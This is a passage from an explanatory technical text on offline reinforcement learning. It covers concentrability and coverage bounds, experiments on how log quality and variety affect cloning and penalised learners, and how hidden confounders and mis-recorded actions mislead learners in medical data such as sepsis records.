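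For sequences of decisions, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measure coverage in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* by the single-policy concentrability coefficient

C* = max over all (s, a) of d*(s, a) / d_log(s, a)

Here d*(s, a) is the share of the best policy's visits that go to state s and action a, with later visits counting less, and d_log(s, a) is the pair's share of the log. If the best policy makes 2% of its visits to a pair that accounts for 0.1% of the log, C* is at least 20. C* equals 1 when the log matches the best policy exactly, and is infinite if the best policy visits even one pair that is missing from the log. The definition also works with another good policy in place of the best one.

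Older theory required the log to cover whatever any possible policy would visit. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that, under this requirement, the amount of data needed depends on the size of the state space and becomes enormous. C* measures only the worst mismatch between the log and one policy. Singh and colleagues use differential concentrability, which describes how that mismatch varies between states.

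Chen and colleagues analyse a learner that estimates the next-state probabilities from the log and subtracts a margin from every critic target. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, its error is at most

J(π*) − J(π) ≲ √[S·C* / ((1 − γ)³·N)]

where N is the number of records. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions, known rewards, independent records and a finite C*. The learner doesn't need to know C*. The monograph also proves a matching lower bound for C* above 2, so no method can do substantially better on every such problem.

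With S states and episodes of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, reaching an error of ε takes about H³·S·C*/ε² episodes. Doubling C* doubles the data needed, and halving the error quadruples it. With 100 states, 20 steps, C* = 10 and an error of 1 out of a maximum return of 20, the formula gives 8 million episodes before constants and logarithms. It is therefore more useful for comparing logs than for deciding whether a particular log is large enough.

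### From imitation to general offline learning

When an expert produced the whole log, the error of cloning falls as 1/N. The usual rate in offline reinforcement learning is 1/√N, which is much slower. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that C* connects the two. Their clearest result covers problems with one decision per episode and at least two states, where the best achievable error is, up to constants and logarithms,

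√[S·(C* − 1)/N] + S/N

The first term is zero at C* = 1, leaving only the imitation rate, and it dominates as C* grows. A pessimistic learner achieves the combined rate for every value of C* without knowing that value.

With 100 states and 10,000 records, the second term, the imitation term, is 0.01. The first is 0 for a pure expert log, 0.01 at C* = 1.01, 0.1 at C* = 2 and 0.3 at C* = 10. A log in which 1% of the records come from someone other than the expert can have a C* of about 1.01, so in the worst case those records add as much error as the imitation term. For longer sequences, the paper proves the fast rate for C* below 1 + 1/N and the slow rate for C* above about 1.1, and conjectures that pessimism is also optimal between these thresholds.

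Pessimism isn't always the best way to use a good log. If there is only one state and the best action makes up more than half the log, picking the most common action gives an error that falls exponentially with N, while the pessimistic learner's error bound falls only as 1/√N. But if the best action makes up 40% of the log and a worse one 60%, picking the most common action fails however large the log becomes. Relying on the faster method therefore requires knowing beforehand that the log is good.

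### A log with 10% expert episodes

Suppose that 10% of the episodes in a log come from an expert who always lifts the mug, that the other 90% are failures, and that all episodes are equally long. Whatever the failures contain,

d_log = 0.1·d_expert + 0.9·d_failures ≥ 0.1·d_expert

so C*, with the expert as the comparison policy, is at most 10. It is exactly 10 if the failures never include some step that the expert relies on, such as closing the gripper at the right moment.

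By the pessimistic rate, this log needs up to ten times as many records as one with C* = 1 to reach the same error. At ten times the size, it contains as many expert records as the purely expert log, so in the worst case the failures add nothing useful but do little harm. This comparison uses the slower 1/√N rate for both logs. Someone who knew that a log was purely expert could clone it and might need far less data. As the log grows, the pessimistic policy's success rate approaches the expert's 100%.

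Cloning does not improve in this way, because more data of the same kind only makes the policy a closer copy of the mixture. Even with unlimited data, the cloned policy visits each state-action pair as often as the log does, so it succeeds in about 10% of attempts. A guarantee of performing at most slightly worse than the log's average also ensures only about 10% success. SPIBB may learn a much better policy once the expert's actions pass its threshold, but its theorem guarantees that improvement only with the enormous counts calculated above.

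A log can have a low C* without containing a single complete success, because C* compares state-action pairs, not whole episodes. In the earlier stitching example, the trips from A to B and from B to C together cover the trip from A to C.

### The best policy that uses only logged actions

If the same operators went on recording forever, the best policy a learner could find without guessing about untried actions is the in-sample optimal policy. Hu and colleagues define its value by restricting the critic's maximum to actions that the behaviour policy takes:

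V(s) = max over actions with π_β(a|s) > 0 of [r(s, a) + γ · average V(s′)]

Suppose lifting the mug from underneath is worth 6, but no operator tries it. The in-sample optimum is still the handle grip, at 4. The log would be the same if lifting from underneath were worth 0, so no method could tell the two cases apart from the records alone. A learner can exceed the in-sample optimum only by generalising, for example by assuming that similar grips have similar results. Neural networks do this, at the risk of extrapolation error.

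The definition does not depend on how often an action occurs. A handle grip that makes up 0.5% of the log counts as fully available, although C* for this one decision would be 200. The in-sample optimum is the limit as the log grows, and C* determines how much data it takes to get close to it.

A fixed KL penalty does not reach this ceiling, but Hu and colleagues prove that, in finite problems with exact values, repeating the penalised update reaches it if each round uses the latest policy as the new reference. In a single state, t rounds at strength τ have the same effect as one round at τ/t. Four rounds at τ = 1 therefore raise the handle's share from 5% to 99.8%, the figure given earlier for τ = 0.25.

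### Checking coverage and scaling up

Nobody can calculate C* from the log alone, because it depends on which states and actions the best policy would visit. In the mug example, C* is 20 if the best action is the handle grip, which makes up 5% of the log, and infinite if lifting from underneath is better. *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that it is hard to collect data that covers an unknown optimal policy, or even to check whether existing data does. The limit of 10 in the previous example depended on knowing the expert's share of the log, and it does not apply to policies better than the expert.

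A pessimistic learner can find a near-optimal policy even when the logged data are insufficient to confirm that it is near-optimal. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022) prove in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* that verifying such a policy can require more coverage than learning it. Verification also requires evidence that the alternatives are no better.

Estimating the return of one policy is a more modest aim, but still difficult for long tasks. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to logged episodes whose actions the new policy is more likely to take. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the amount of data this requires can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy always takes the first, only about one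 episode in a million matches the new policy for 20 steps. A critic can avoid this problem by combining records from different episodes that pass through the same states, but only under further assumptions.

Those assumptions are the main obstacle to extending the guarantees to neural networks. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so S is enormous and nearly every count is 0 or 1. Theory for such problems replaces S with a measure of how many different functions the critic can represent. In supervised learning, it is enough that the model can represent the correct function. Jiang and Xie stress that this is often not enough in reinforcement learning, where the critic's training targets depend on its own estimates. A common stronger assumption is Bellman completeness, which requires that the critic can represent the exact target for every estimate it might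 produce. Steier (2025) warns in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that applying bounds for linear models to arbitrary neural-network features can give false confidence. He recommends estimating coverage before using a policy, and not deploying it where coverage is poor.

Guarantees of safe policy improvement also largely concern small, finite problems, as Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note in *Deep SPI*. But Laroche and colleagues built a neural version of SPIBB, which replaces the exact count with a score for how many nearby logged states have the same action. In a simulated helicopter task, standard deep Q-learning did worse than the behaviour policy. The neural SPIBB improved on the behaviour policy's average return at thresholds of 1 or more, and on its return in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. This is good evidence that the copying rule can work beyond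 small grids. However, the researchers chose a task in which the distance between two states is a sensible measure of similarity, which it generally isn't for raw camera images.

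## How much data quality matters in experiments

In theory, how well a log covers a good policy matters much more than the log's average quality, but nobody can calculate C*, the measure of this coverage, from the log alone. Experimenters therefore use simpler measures of how well the logged behaviour performs and how varied it is. Their results differ on which matters more, largely because they use different algorithms, rewards and task lengths.

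### Two measures of a log

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced both measures. Trajectory quality (TQ) is the average return of the logged episodes on a scale from random to expert play:

TQ = (average return of the log − random return) / (expert return − random return)

This works like the D4RL score divided by 100, but it rates the log instead of the learned policy. State-action coverage (SACo) compares the log with a reference log of the same size from the same task:

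SACo = distinct state-action pairs in the log / distinct pairs in the reference log

The paper's reference dataset is the log of a policy's whole training run, from beginner to expert, which should be unusually varied. If a log of the robot arm has 2,000 distinct state-action pairs and the reference has 8,000, SACo is 0.25. If the operators lift the mug in 70% of attempts, while random movement never lifts it and an expert always does, TQ is 0.7, ignoring discounting.

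TQ and SACo can both be misleading. The log with 10% expert episodes and 90% failures has a TQ of only 0.1, yet a pessimistic learner can approach expert performance with enough of that data. SACo gives every state-action pair equal weight, so a thousand different arm movements far from the mug raise it as much as a thousand different grips. It also counts each pair only once, however often it appears in the log, whereas the guarantees depend on the number of records.

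### What 6,750 training runs found

The paper tested nine algorithms on six small simulated tasks with discrete actions and no randomness in the outcomes. For each task it generated five kinds of log: random play, expert play, a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data, play by an expert that acted at random 20% of the time, and the full training record. Repeating this five times produced 150 logs, and training each algorithm five times on each log made 6,750 runs.

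Behaviour cloning did well only on logs with high TQ, where it was competitive with the best offline methods. Q-learning without an imitation penalty needed high SACo, as expected given extrapolation error. BCQ, CQL and a form of weighted cloning did well when either measure was high or both were moderate. On average, these three methods beat unconstrained Q-learning, especially on narrow logs of good behaviour.

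An imitation penalty reduces the need for broad coverage if the behaviour it preserves is good. It should work worst on a log that is both narrow and mediocre, such as one from operators who share the same bad habit. None of the five recipes is designed to produce such a log, since random play is poor but usually varied, and expert play is narrow but good.

### When offline learning beats cloning

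Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches in theory and then in experiments. Their bounds assume that no episode can return more than 1, as when a robot earns a single reward for success. With S states, N records and an effective task length of H = 1/(1 − γ), the possible loss in return is, up to constants and logarithms,

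cloning: (C* − 1)·H/2 + S·H/N

pessimistic learning: √(C*·S·H/N) + C*·S·H/N

With 100 states, H = 100, a million records and a purely expert log (C* = 1), the upper bound is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for pessimistic learning. The bounds are equal when C* is about 1.002. When C* is 1.01, cloning's bound is 0.51 and pessimistic learning's is still 0.11. Because these are upper bounds, they don't determine which method will do better on a particular log. But more data shrinks every term except the first term in cloning's bound, which comes from copying behaviour that isn't optimal.

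For C* = 1, the researchers prove that no method can improve on cloning's rate in the worst case. They identify two situations in which offline learning may still outperform cloning with expert or nearly expert data. One is a change in starting positions between recording and use, which raises C* even if the expert never made a mistake. The other is a task with few critical states, meaning states where only a few actions are good enough. For example, a robot arm can approach a mug along many paths but must close its gripper precisely. Rewards let the learner settle on any adequate approach, while cloning uses data to reproduce the expert's exact choices.

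The experiments support the point about starting positions only in some tasks. In a medium-sized AntMaze, cloning trained on expert data reached the goal in 53.2% of attempts and CQL in 55.9%. When the expert data had more varied starting positions, cloning reached it in 55.2% and CQL in 67.0%. In a larger maze, neither method exceeded 6% with either dataset. Cloning outperformed CQL on a door-opening task with data recorded by people, at 86.3% against 79.1%.

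The largest differences came from noisy data. The researchers compared expert logs with equally large logs that included failed attempts by noisy versions of the scripted expert. The table gives success rates on three simulated manipulation tasks.

| Task | Cloning, expert log | CQL, expert log | CQL, noisy expert log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
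| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Replacing cloning with CQL on the expert log gained 9 to 32 percentage points, and replacing the expert log with the noisy one gained another 40 to 62. An expert log contains few mistakes, so a critic can't learn from it how much a mistake lowers the return or how to recover from one. The noisy log adds mistakes and recoveries while staying near competent behaviour. The tasks lasted roughly 40 to 80 steps, long enough for a cloned policy's errors to compound.

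Kumar and colleagues also derive a bound for noisy data in which the loss grows with √H, compared with H for cloning. This bound is much weaker evidence than the success rates. At H = 100 it is about 10 before constants, and no return in this setting can exceed 1, so it doesn't rule out any outcome.

### Learning to schedule from random solutions

Noisy expert data is still close to expert data, but van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, trained on random decisions. Their task was job-shop scheduling, where a factory must assign the operations of many jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Their method, CDQAC, adds CQL's penalty to a critic that estimates a range of possible returns. They compared it with other learners on four logs.

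The table shows the percentage by which each learned policy's finishing time exceeded the best known time, so lower is better. Each log came from simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm (which improves a population of schedules by recombining them), both together, or random choices. SACo values are relative to the dispatching-rule log.

| Log | TQ | SACo | Cloning | IQL | CDQAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
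| Dispatching rules | 0.58 | 1.00 | 29.1 | 19.9 | 12.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.89 | 2.96 | 13.9 | 20.7 | 13.1 |
| Both | 0.81 | 3.96 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| Random choices | 0.58 | 7.70 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 10.7 |

CDQAC did best on the random log and worst on the highest-quality log. Across these logs and some modified versions of the dispatching-rule log, the rank correlation between SACo and CDQAC's excess time was −0.946, while for TQ it was 0.157 and not statistically significant. However, the ranking of the logs depended on the algorithm. Cloning did best on the genetic algorithm's schedules, and IQL did slightly worse on the random log than on any other.

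The logs also differed in size. Each problem had 100 random schedules but only 16 from the dispatching rules, so part of the difference in SACo reflects the amount of data. Size alone can't explain the ranking, because the genetic algorithm supplied 200 schedules per problem. In a separate test, CDQAC did nearly as well with 1% to 5% of the training problems as with all of them.

A good result relative to other learners does not show that random data can replace a good source. CDQAC improved greatly on the random schedules, which were 28.2% over the best known time. But the genetic algorithm's schedules were only 6.7% over the best known time, and CDQAC beat that figure only when it could generate 100 schedules for each problem and keep the best.

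van Remmerden and colleagues attribute the value of random data to two features of scheduling. After every decision, the reward is minus the amount by which that decision extends the schedule, so the rewards add up exactly to the quantity the factory cares about. Every complete schedule also has the same number of decisions, so a random policy reaches the end as reliably as an expert. In most robot tasks a random policy soon falls over.

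The researchers tested this explanation by changing the training data for small problems with 10 jobs and 5 machines. With the original data, CDQAC's results on the four logs were within 0.4 percentage points of one another, with the random log narrowly ahead. The random log became the worst of the four when they gave the reward only at the end, replaced every penalty with −1, or gave each episode a 10% chance of stopping at every step.

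The first two changes support the argument about rewards, although the end-only reward made little difference, with results of 13.7% for the random log and 12.9% for the best log. The third test is harder to interpret. These problems have about 50 operations, so only about one episode in 200 would reach the end. That removed late decisions from all four logs, whereas in a real robot task weak behaviour would end episodes early much more often than expert behaviour. The test shows that losing late states does a lot of harm, but it doesn't reproduce experts' advantage in reaching them.

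### Medium taxi data against better but narrower data

In a smaller but more practical example, *Learning to Control Autonomous Fleets from Observation via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schmidt, Gammelli and colleagues, 2023) uses taxi records from three cities to simulate a fleet of self-driving cars. The policy decides how to spread idle cars over the city, and the reward is the operator's profit. CQL learned from logs of 10,000 decisions made by policies at different stages of training.

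In the New York simulation, the medium log came from a policy that earned 76% of an expert's profit, and the high-quality log came from one that earned 89%. CQL earned more after training on the medium log ($53,100) than on the high-quality log ($52,000). The same happened in Shenzhen, where it earned $61,600 and $59,700 respectively. The New York difference is small compared with the variation in the results, so the Shenzhen difference is more convincing. Expert logs gave the best results in all three cities.

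As the fleet policy improved during training, it also became more consistent, so the high-quality logs contained a narrower range of actions. In New York, the researchers' measure of action spread fell from 0.42 in the medium log to 0.16 in the high-quality log. San Francisco's high-quality log had a spread of 0.47, wider than New York's medium log, and the result there was $14,300 with the high-quality log and $14,200 with the medium one. The medium log therefore gave the better result where the high-quality log was much less varied. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a penalised policy had more freedom to move away from the average logged action when the log was more varied.

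Schmidt and colleagues also tested a narrow, imperfect log generated by a fixed rule that earned 88% of the expert's profit in New York and had an action spread of only 0.03. CQL improved on the rule by $1,300, compared with $10,500 for the medium log. Such a log is close to the hardest case for an imitation penalty, even though the rule was fairly competent.

Variety in the log also helped policies transfer to new cities. After training on New York data, the policy from the medium log earned slightly more than the one from the expert log in each of four other cities, including $60,000 against $59,300 in Shenzhen. The expert's behaviour suited New York, and its log had little information about alternatives that might suit another city.

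### Sixteen robots and mostly poor data

On D4RL's HalfCheetah logs, both TD3+BC and cloning generally did better with better data. The pattern was less regular in a newer test by Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026). In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, they trained single policies to control 16 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. Each log contained a million steps per robot. In the poorest log, 70% of the steps came from early training and 30% from a nearly expert stage. The table gives average returns, which are not on the D4RL scale.

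| Log | Cloning | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, forward | 63.3 | 52.1 | 63.4 |
| Expert, backward | 67.2 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| Whole training run, forward | 49.7 | 55.7 | 54.6 |
| Whole training run, backward | 42.9 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| 70% suboptimal, forward | 30.5 | 35.7 | 36.6 |
| 70% suboptimal, backward | 41.4 | 34.8 | 38.7 |

Using rewards helped on the whole-run logs whether the robots walked forward or backward. On the 70% suboptimal logs, it helped when they walked forward, but cloning beat both alternatives when they walked backward. A large share of poor data therefore doesn't guarantee that offline learning beats cloning. TD3+BC did better on the whole-run logs than on the expert logs, even though the whole-run logs contained worse behaviour on average. Their variety may have given its critic more information about actions near the expert's, but the experiment doesn't isolate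 that cause.

Part of the damage from poor data came from training the robots together. With expert logs, IQL did as well with one policy for all robots as with a separate policy for each. With the 70% suboptimal forward log, using a shared policy raised the four-legged Unitree Go2's return from 13.8 to 52.4 but lowered the two-legged Unitree G1's from 78.9 to 0.9. Abe and colleagues found that poor data made the robots' training updates point in opposing directions more often, especially when the robots had different bodies.

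They reduced the conflict by grouping similar robots and updating the policy for one group at a time. In their direct comparison, this raised IQL's return from 37.6 to 52.0. Grouping also increased the number of policy updates, and ordinary IQL reached 44.2 when given the same number, so the extra updates account for a little under half of the gain. Because the log was the same throughout, some of the loss that looked like a limit of the data came from how the policy was trained.

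### Getting the critic's knowledge into the policy

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained the critic and the policy separately, varied the amount of data for each, and compared methods in eight simulated environments, using 15,488 runs in total. The method for turning the critic into a policy often mattered more than the method for training the critic.

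The main comparison was between weighted cloning (AWR) and DDPG+BC, which trains its policy much as TD3+BC does. DDPG+BC did better than AWR or about as well in 15 of 16 combinations of environment and critic, and AWR did better in the other, a manipulation task that used camera images. On a walking robot with highly varied exploratory data and IQL's critic, DDPG+BC averaged a return of 191 and AWR averaged 99.

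The exact solution to weighted cloning makes full use of the critic, as shown earlier, but a network trained on limited data may not reach it. An action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so a few records can dominate training, and the policy then overfits to them. AWR also tends to keep the policy's actions within the range of the logged actions. DDPG+BC can go slightly beyond that range, which helps if the critic is accurate there and hurts otherwise.

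Park and colleagues then trained the offline policies further in the simulator and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, this training brought the actions closer to the expert's in the states the policy visited, but not in the logged states. This suggests that the policies had already learned about as much as they could in logged states and were failing in unfamiliar ones. The measure has limits, because an action can differ from the expert's and still be good.

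If unfamiliar states are the problem, a log that covers more states should help. The researchers tested this by adding increasing amounts of noise to an expert's actions during data collection. In a large ant maze with 10 million records, DDPG+BC's score rose from 65 without noise to 97 with the most noise. On a task of rotating a pen in a robot hand, with a million records, its score rose from 118 to 143.

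Whether noise helped depended on the size of the log. With only 100,000 records, noise lowered the maze score from 54 to 38. A small noisy log spreads its records thinly over many situations, so it may cover more states but provide less information about the ones that matter. The pen task was less sensitive, and its score rose slightly from 119 to 123 at the smallest log size.

### Quality against coverage

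The evidence suggests that cloning depends more on quality than on breadth. In the scheduling experiments, it did better with the genetic algorithm's log, which had high TQ, than with the random log, which had high SACo. Q-learning without a penalty depends more on breadth. Penalised methods fall in between, and they can benefit from broad data if the critic identifies the better actions and the penalty still allows the policy to choose them. Quality still matters for these methods because the penalty preserves some of the logged behaviour, as the comparison of clones from the best and worst 5% of episodes showed.

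Whether more varied data helps does not depend only on the algorithm. IQL gained nothing from random schedules, but in the ant maze its critic led to better policies when the expert's actions were noisier. This may be because noise around an expert adds records near the states that a good policy visits, while random decisions spread them everywhere. That distinction is central to C*, but neither TQ nor SACo measures it.

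Informative rewards make random data more useful because they show which parts of a bad episode were good. The manipulation tasks had sparse rewards but still benefited greatly from noisy data. A noisy expert can supply both successes and informative failures for the critic to compare. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, a random policy may never reach the exit, leaving the critic no rewards to learn from even if SACo is very high.

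Recorded mistakes are more useful in longer tasks, because a cloned policy has more time to make mistakes of its own and then needs to recover. Purely random data is less useful in longer tasks where failure ends the episode, since few random episodes reach the later states. Scheduling doesn't have this problem because every episode runs to completion. For most robot tasks, it is better to collect data from a competent operator whose actions vary somewhat, with enough records to make that variation informative. Random collection makes sense mainly when all episodes reach the important decisions and the rewards distinguish good choices from bad ones.

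### Settings chosen with the help of a simulator

Some of these scores depend on choices that could not be made from a real log alone. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested each policy in its environment at intervals during training and reported the best result. A method therefore received full credit for a good policy even if further training ruined it. This probably inflates the scores of unconstrained Q-learning, whose training is prone to collapse. Park and colleagues used the scores of the resulting policies to choose the strength of the imitation term separately for each combination of method and data size.

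Kumar and colleagues were stricter with CQL, which they tuned without running its policies. They watched the critic's estimates during training, and when the values became extremely negative, they randomly switched off parts of the network to reduce overfitting. For cloning, they reported the best policy from any point in training, which gave it an advantage and makes CQL's wins in their comparison more credible. But CQL needed the tuning. On the expert log from the medium maze, it reached the goal in 20.8% of attempts without tuning and 55.9% with it, compared with 53.2% for cloning.

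## Logs that hide the reasons for decisions

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) defines a hidden confounder as an unrecorded fact that affects both the logged action and its outcome. For example, an operator may slow down because a mug is wet, which the robot's camera doesn't show. Doctors often act on such facts too, such as how ill a patient looks. More data of the same kind won't correct the mistakes that these missing facts cause a learner to make.

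### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill. A treatment helps both groups, and clinicians give it mostly to the severely ill patients.

| | Survival without treatment | Survival with treatment | Share the clinicians treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.90 | 0.95 | 10% |
| Severe | 0.40 | 0.60 | 90% |

If the log omits severity, it shows only that treated patients survive less often than untreated patients. Nine in ten treated patients were severely ill, so the treated group's overall survival rate is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.635. One in ten untreated patients was severely ill, so the untreated group's rate is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85.

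In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the error as the difference between two averages over the hidden fact u:

average reward in the log after action a = Σ r(a, u) · P(u|a)

average reward if everyone receives action a = Σ r(a, u) · P(u)

For treatment, the first average gives severe patients a weight of 0.9, and the second gives them a weight of 0.5. The second average is 0.775, which is the survival rate if the hospital treated everyone. A critic trained on the log learns the first average. The next table compares the critic's estimates with the truth, using the KL penalty for the two middle policies.

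| Policy | Survival estimated from the log | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0.850 | 0.650 |
| Penalty strength τ = 0.1 | 0.828 | 0.663 |
| Penalty strength τ = 1 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Clone (treats half, at random) | 0.7425 | 0.7125 |
| Treat everyone | 0.635 | 0.775 |

The estimates rank these policies in reverse order. A learner that relies on the critic alone never treats, and its survival rate is below the clinicians' 0.7425. An imitation penalty reduces the harm by keeping some treatment in the policy, and a stronger penalty gives a better result. But even an infinitely strong penalty only produces the clone, which treats as many patients as the clinicians do without information about which ones need it most. Its survival rate is therefore 0.03 lower than the clinicians'.

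Pessimism about rare actions doesn't help, because neither action is rare. If the comparison policy is to treat everyone, the coverage measure C* is only 2. Safe policy improvement also fails, because both actions are common enough to pass its threshold easily, and its guarantee assumes that the log shows their effects correctly.

### Recovering the missing fact from clues

If the hospital had recorded severity, the learner could avoid the problem by estimating survival separately for mild and severe patients. Sometimes the log contains a proxy variable, a recorded quantity that depends on the hidden confounder. Suppose a nurse marks a concern on the charts of 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Simply adding the mark to the state changes the estimates little, because among patients with the same mark, the treated ones are still sicker. Averaged over all patients, estimated survival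 becomes 0.66 with treatment and 0.82 without.

A second clue makes a full correction possible. Suppose a blood test is also positive for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Among treated patients with a positive test, survival is 0.609 and the nurse marked 78.4% of the charts. Among treated patients with a negative test, survival is 0.708 and the nurse marked 61.5%. Survival and the marking rate both change linearly with the share of severe patients, so a line through these two points gives the survival at any other marking rate. The nurse marks 50% of all charts, and at that rate the line gives a survival of 0.775, the correct answer for treating everyone. The same calculation on untreated patients gives 0.65.

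This works only if, among equally ill patients, the mark and the test are unrelated to each other, to the treatment and to survival. It fails if doctors base treatment on the nurse's mark. We can't check the assumption from the log, because we would need to know which patients were equally ill. Weak clues also put the two points close together, so small sampling errors change the line's slope a lot.

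An instrument is a variable that changes the action but affects the outcome only through that action. A temporary drug shortage might qualify. Liao and colleagues combine instruments, proxies and related variables from several data sources, none of which is sufficient alone. They then choose a policy pessimistically to allow for sampling error. For simple linear problems with one decision per episode, they prove that the loss shrinks as 1/√N, the usual rate without confounding. The guarantee requires the right variables, and those variables must reflect enough of the hidden fact.

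Evidence that proxy methods work comes mostly from simulations. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their proxy-adjusted method, PACE, earned 65% more reward under confounding, on benchmarks they designed themselves. Proxies in real hospital data may be much less informative than simulated ones.

### Bounding the effect of the missing fact

Without suitable clues, a researcher can still ask how wrong the estimates might be. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the marginal sensitivity model, which assumes that knowing a hidden fact would multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by at most Γ. In the hospital example, the overall odds are 1 to 1, but they are 9 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so the correct value of Γ is 9. The table shows the range of survival rates compatible with the log for different values of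 Γ.

| Assumed Γ | Never treat | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounder) | 0.85 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.78 to 0.89 | 0.48 to 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.47 to 0.92 | 0.35 to 0.80 |
| No limit | 0.425 to 0.925 | 0.318 to 0.818 |
| True survival | 0.65 | 0.775 |

At Γ = 2 the two ranges don't overlap, so the analysis appears to prove that treatment is harmful, but neither range contains its policy's true value. At Γ = 9 both do, but they overlap so much that the log can't show which policy is better. The conclusion therefore depends on Γ, which has to come from outside the log. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes sensitivity models as a way to bring in expert knowledge of how strong the confounding is.

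A learner that maximises the worst case still picks the worse option here, because never treating has the higher lower limit in every row. Jin and colleagues also consider the worst-case improvement of a policy, which can be more useful. The clinicians achieve 0.7425, measured directly from the log, and with Γ = 9 neither policy is guaranteed to match that, so a cautious hospital would leave the decision with the clinicians.

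The causal Bellman equation extends the "no limit" row to sequences of decisions. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) derive a lower bound on the value of each action:

lower bound on Q(s, a) = π_β(a|s) · [r + γ · V(s′), averaged over the log] + [1 − π_β(a|s)] · [r_min + γ · V(worst state)]

Here V(s) is the highest lower bound of any action in state s, and r_min is the smallest possible reward. When the demonstrator who produced the data took action a, the usual target applies. When the demonstrator did something else, the equation assumes that a would have led to the worst reward and next state. With one decision and r_min = 0, this gives 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for never treating and 0.3175 for treating, as in the table.

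The derivation requires rewards within known limits and a hidden factor that is drawn afresh at every step. The second condition fits hospitals poorly because the severity of a patient's illness lasts for days.

Li and colleagues tested the causal method on 12 Atari games. The demonstrator could see part of the screen that was masked for the learner. In Pong, the demonstrator hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. The learner could not see the opponent, so shots to the centre looked better than they were. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the causal method averaged 1.04. Ordinary deep Q-learning (DQN) scored 0.10 with the same kind of data, and 0.13 when it trained by playing the masked games.

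That is a large gain, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from handling confounding. The DQN learner that used the demonstrator's data had no protection against extrapolation error, which could have made it fail even without a mask. The causal bound offers some protection, because it uses the worst-case value whenever the demonstrator chose a different action, and so favours the demonstrator's common actions. It therefore acts partly as an imitation penalty, and imitating a strong demonstrator is often enough to score well. Comparing it with cloning or CQL on the same masked data would help separate the two effects. The demonstrator also kept supplying new data throughout training, whereas a fixed log gets no new data.

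*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the log to guide a robot's further practice instead of relying on it for the final policy. The method computes an upper bound on each state's value, assuming the best about untried actions, and uses it to give the robot extra rewards for reaching promising states. These rewards cancel out, leaving the best policy unchanged, so a misleading log can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. In the paper's main example, the simulated robot Hopper couldn't sense the angle of its thigh joint, although the robot that produced the log could. Standard training recovered less than half of the performance possible with full sensing, and adding values that CQL had learned from the log did not solve the problem. The paper's method outperformed both approaches across several simulated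 tasks. Because it requires further practice, it is better suited to robotics than to treating patients.

### When the log records the wrong action

A chart may show that a doctor ordered a drug but not whether or when the nurse gave it. If one record in five, chosen at random, has treatment and non-treatment swapped, and doctors treat 90% of severe patients, the log shows them treating 74%. An imitation penalty then pulls the learned policy towards 74%. The swapped records also distort the critic's estimates. If treatment had been assigned at random to half the patients in the hospital example, a correct log would show a benefit of 0.125, but the log with swapped records would show 0.075.

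Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, use the next state as evidence of which action was really taken. If a patient's blood pressure jumps after an hour with no recorded drug, somebody probably gave one. They prove that the recorded action, the reward and the next state together determine a policy's true value, provided that the recorded action is more accurate than a guess and that all three are independent of one another given the current state and true action. The rate of recording errors may depend on the patient's recorded condition. The method estimates how good a given policy is, and the paper applies it to sepsis records, where late charting and coding mistakes are common concerns.

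The independence condition fails in the earlier example of hidden severity, because severity would affect both the next state and survival. It would also fail if staff charted late precisely when a patient suddenly got worse. So this remedy applies to clerical errors in records that are otherwise complete.

### Sepsis treatment and the AI Clinician

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best-known clinical test of offline reinforcement learning. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains that sepsis became a recurring benchmark because it involves a series of important decisions and has large sets of records. The paper adds that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the record only partly captures. This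 is the same problem as in the hospital example.

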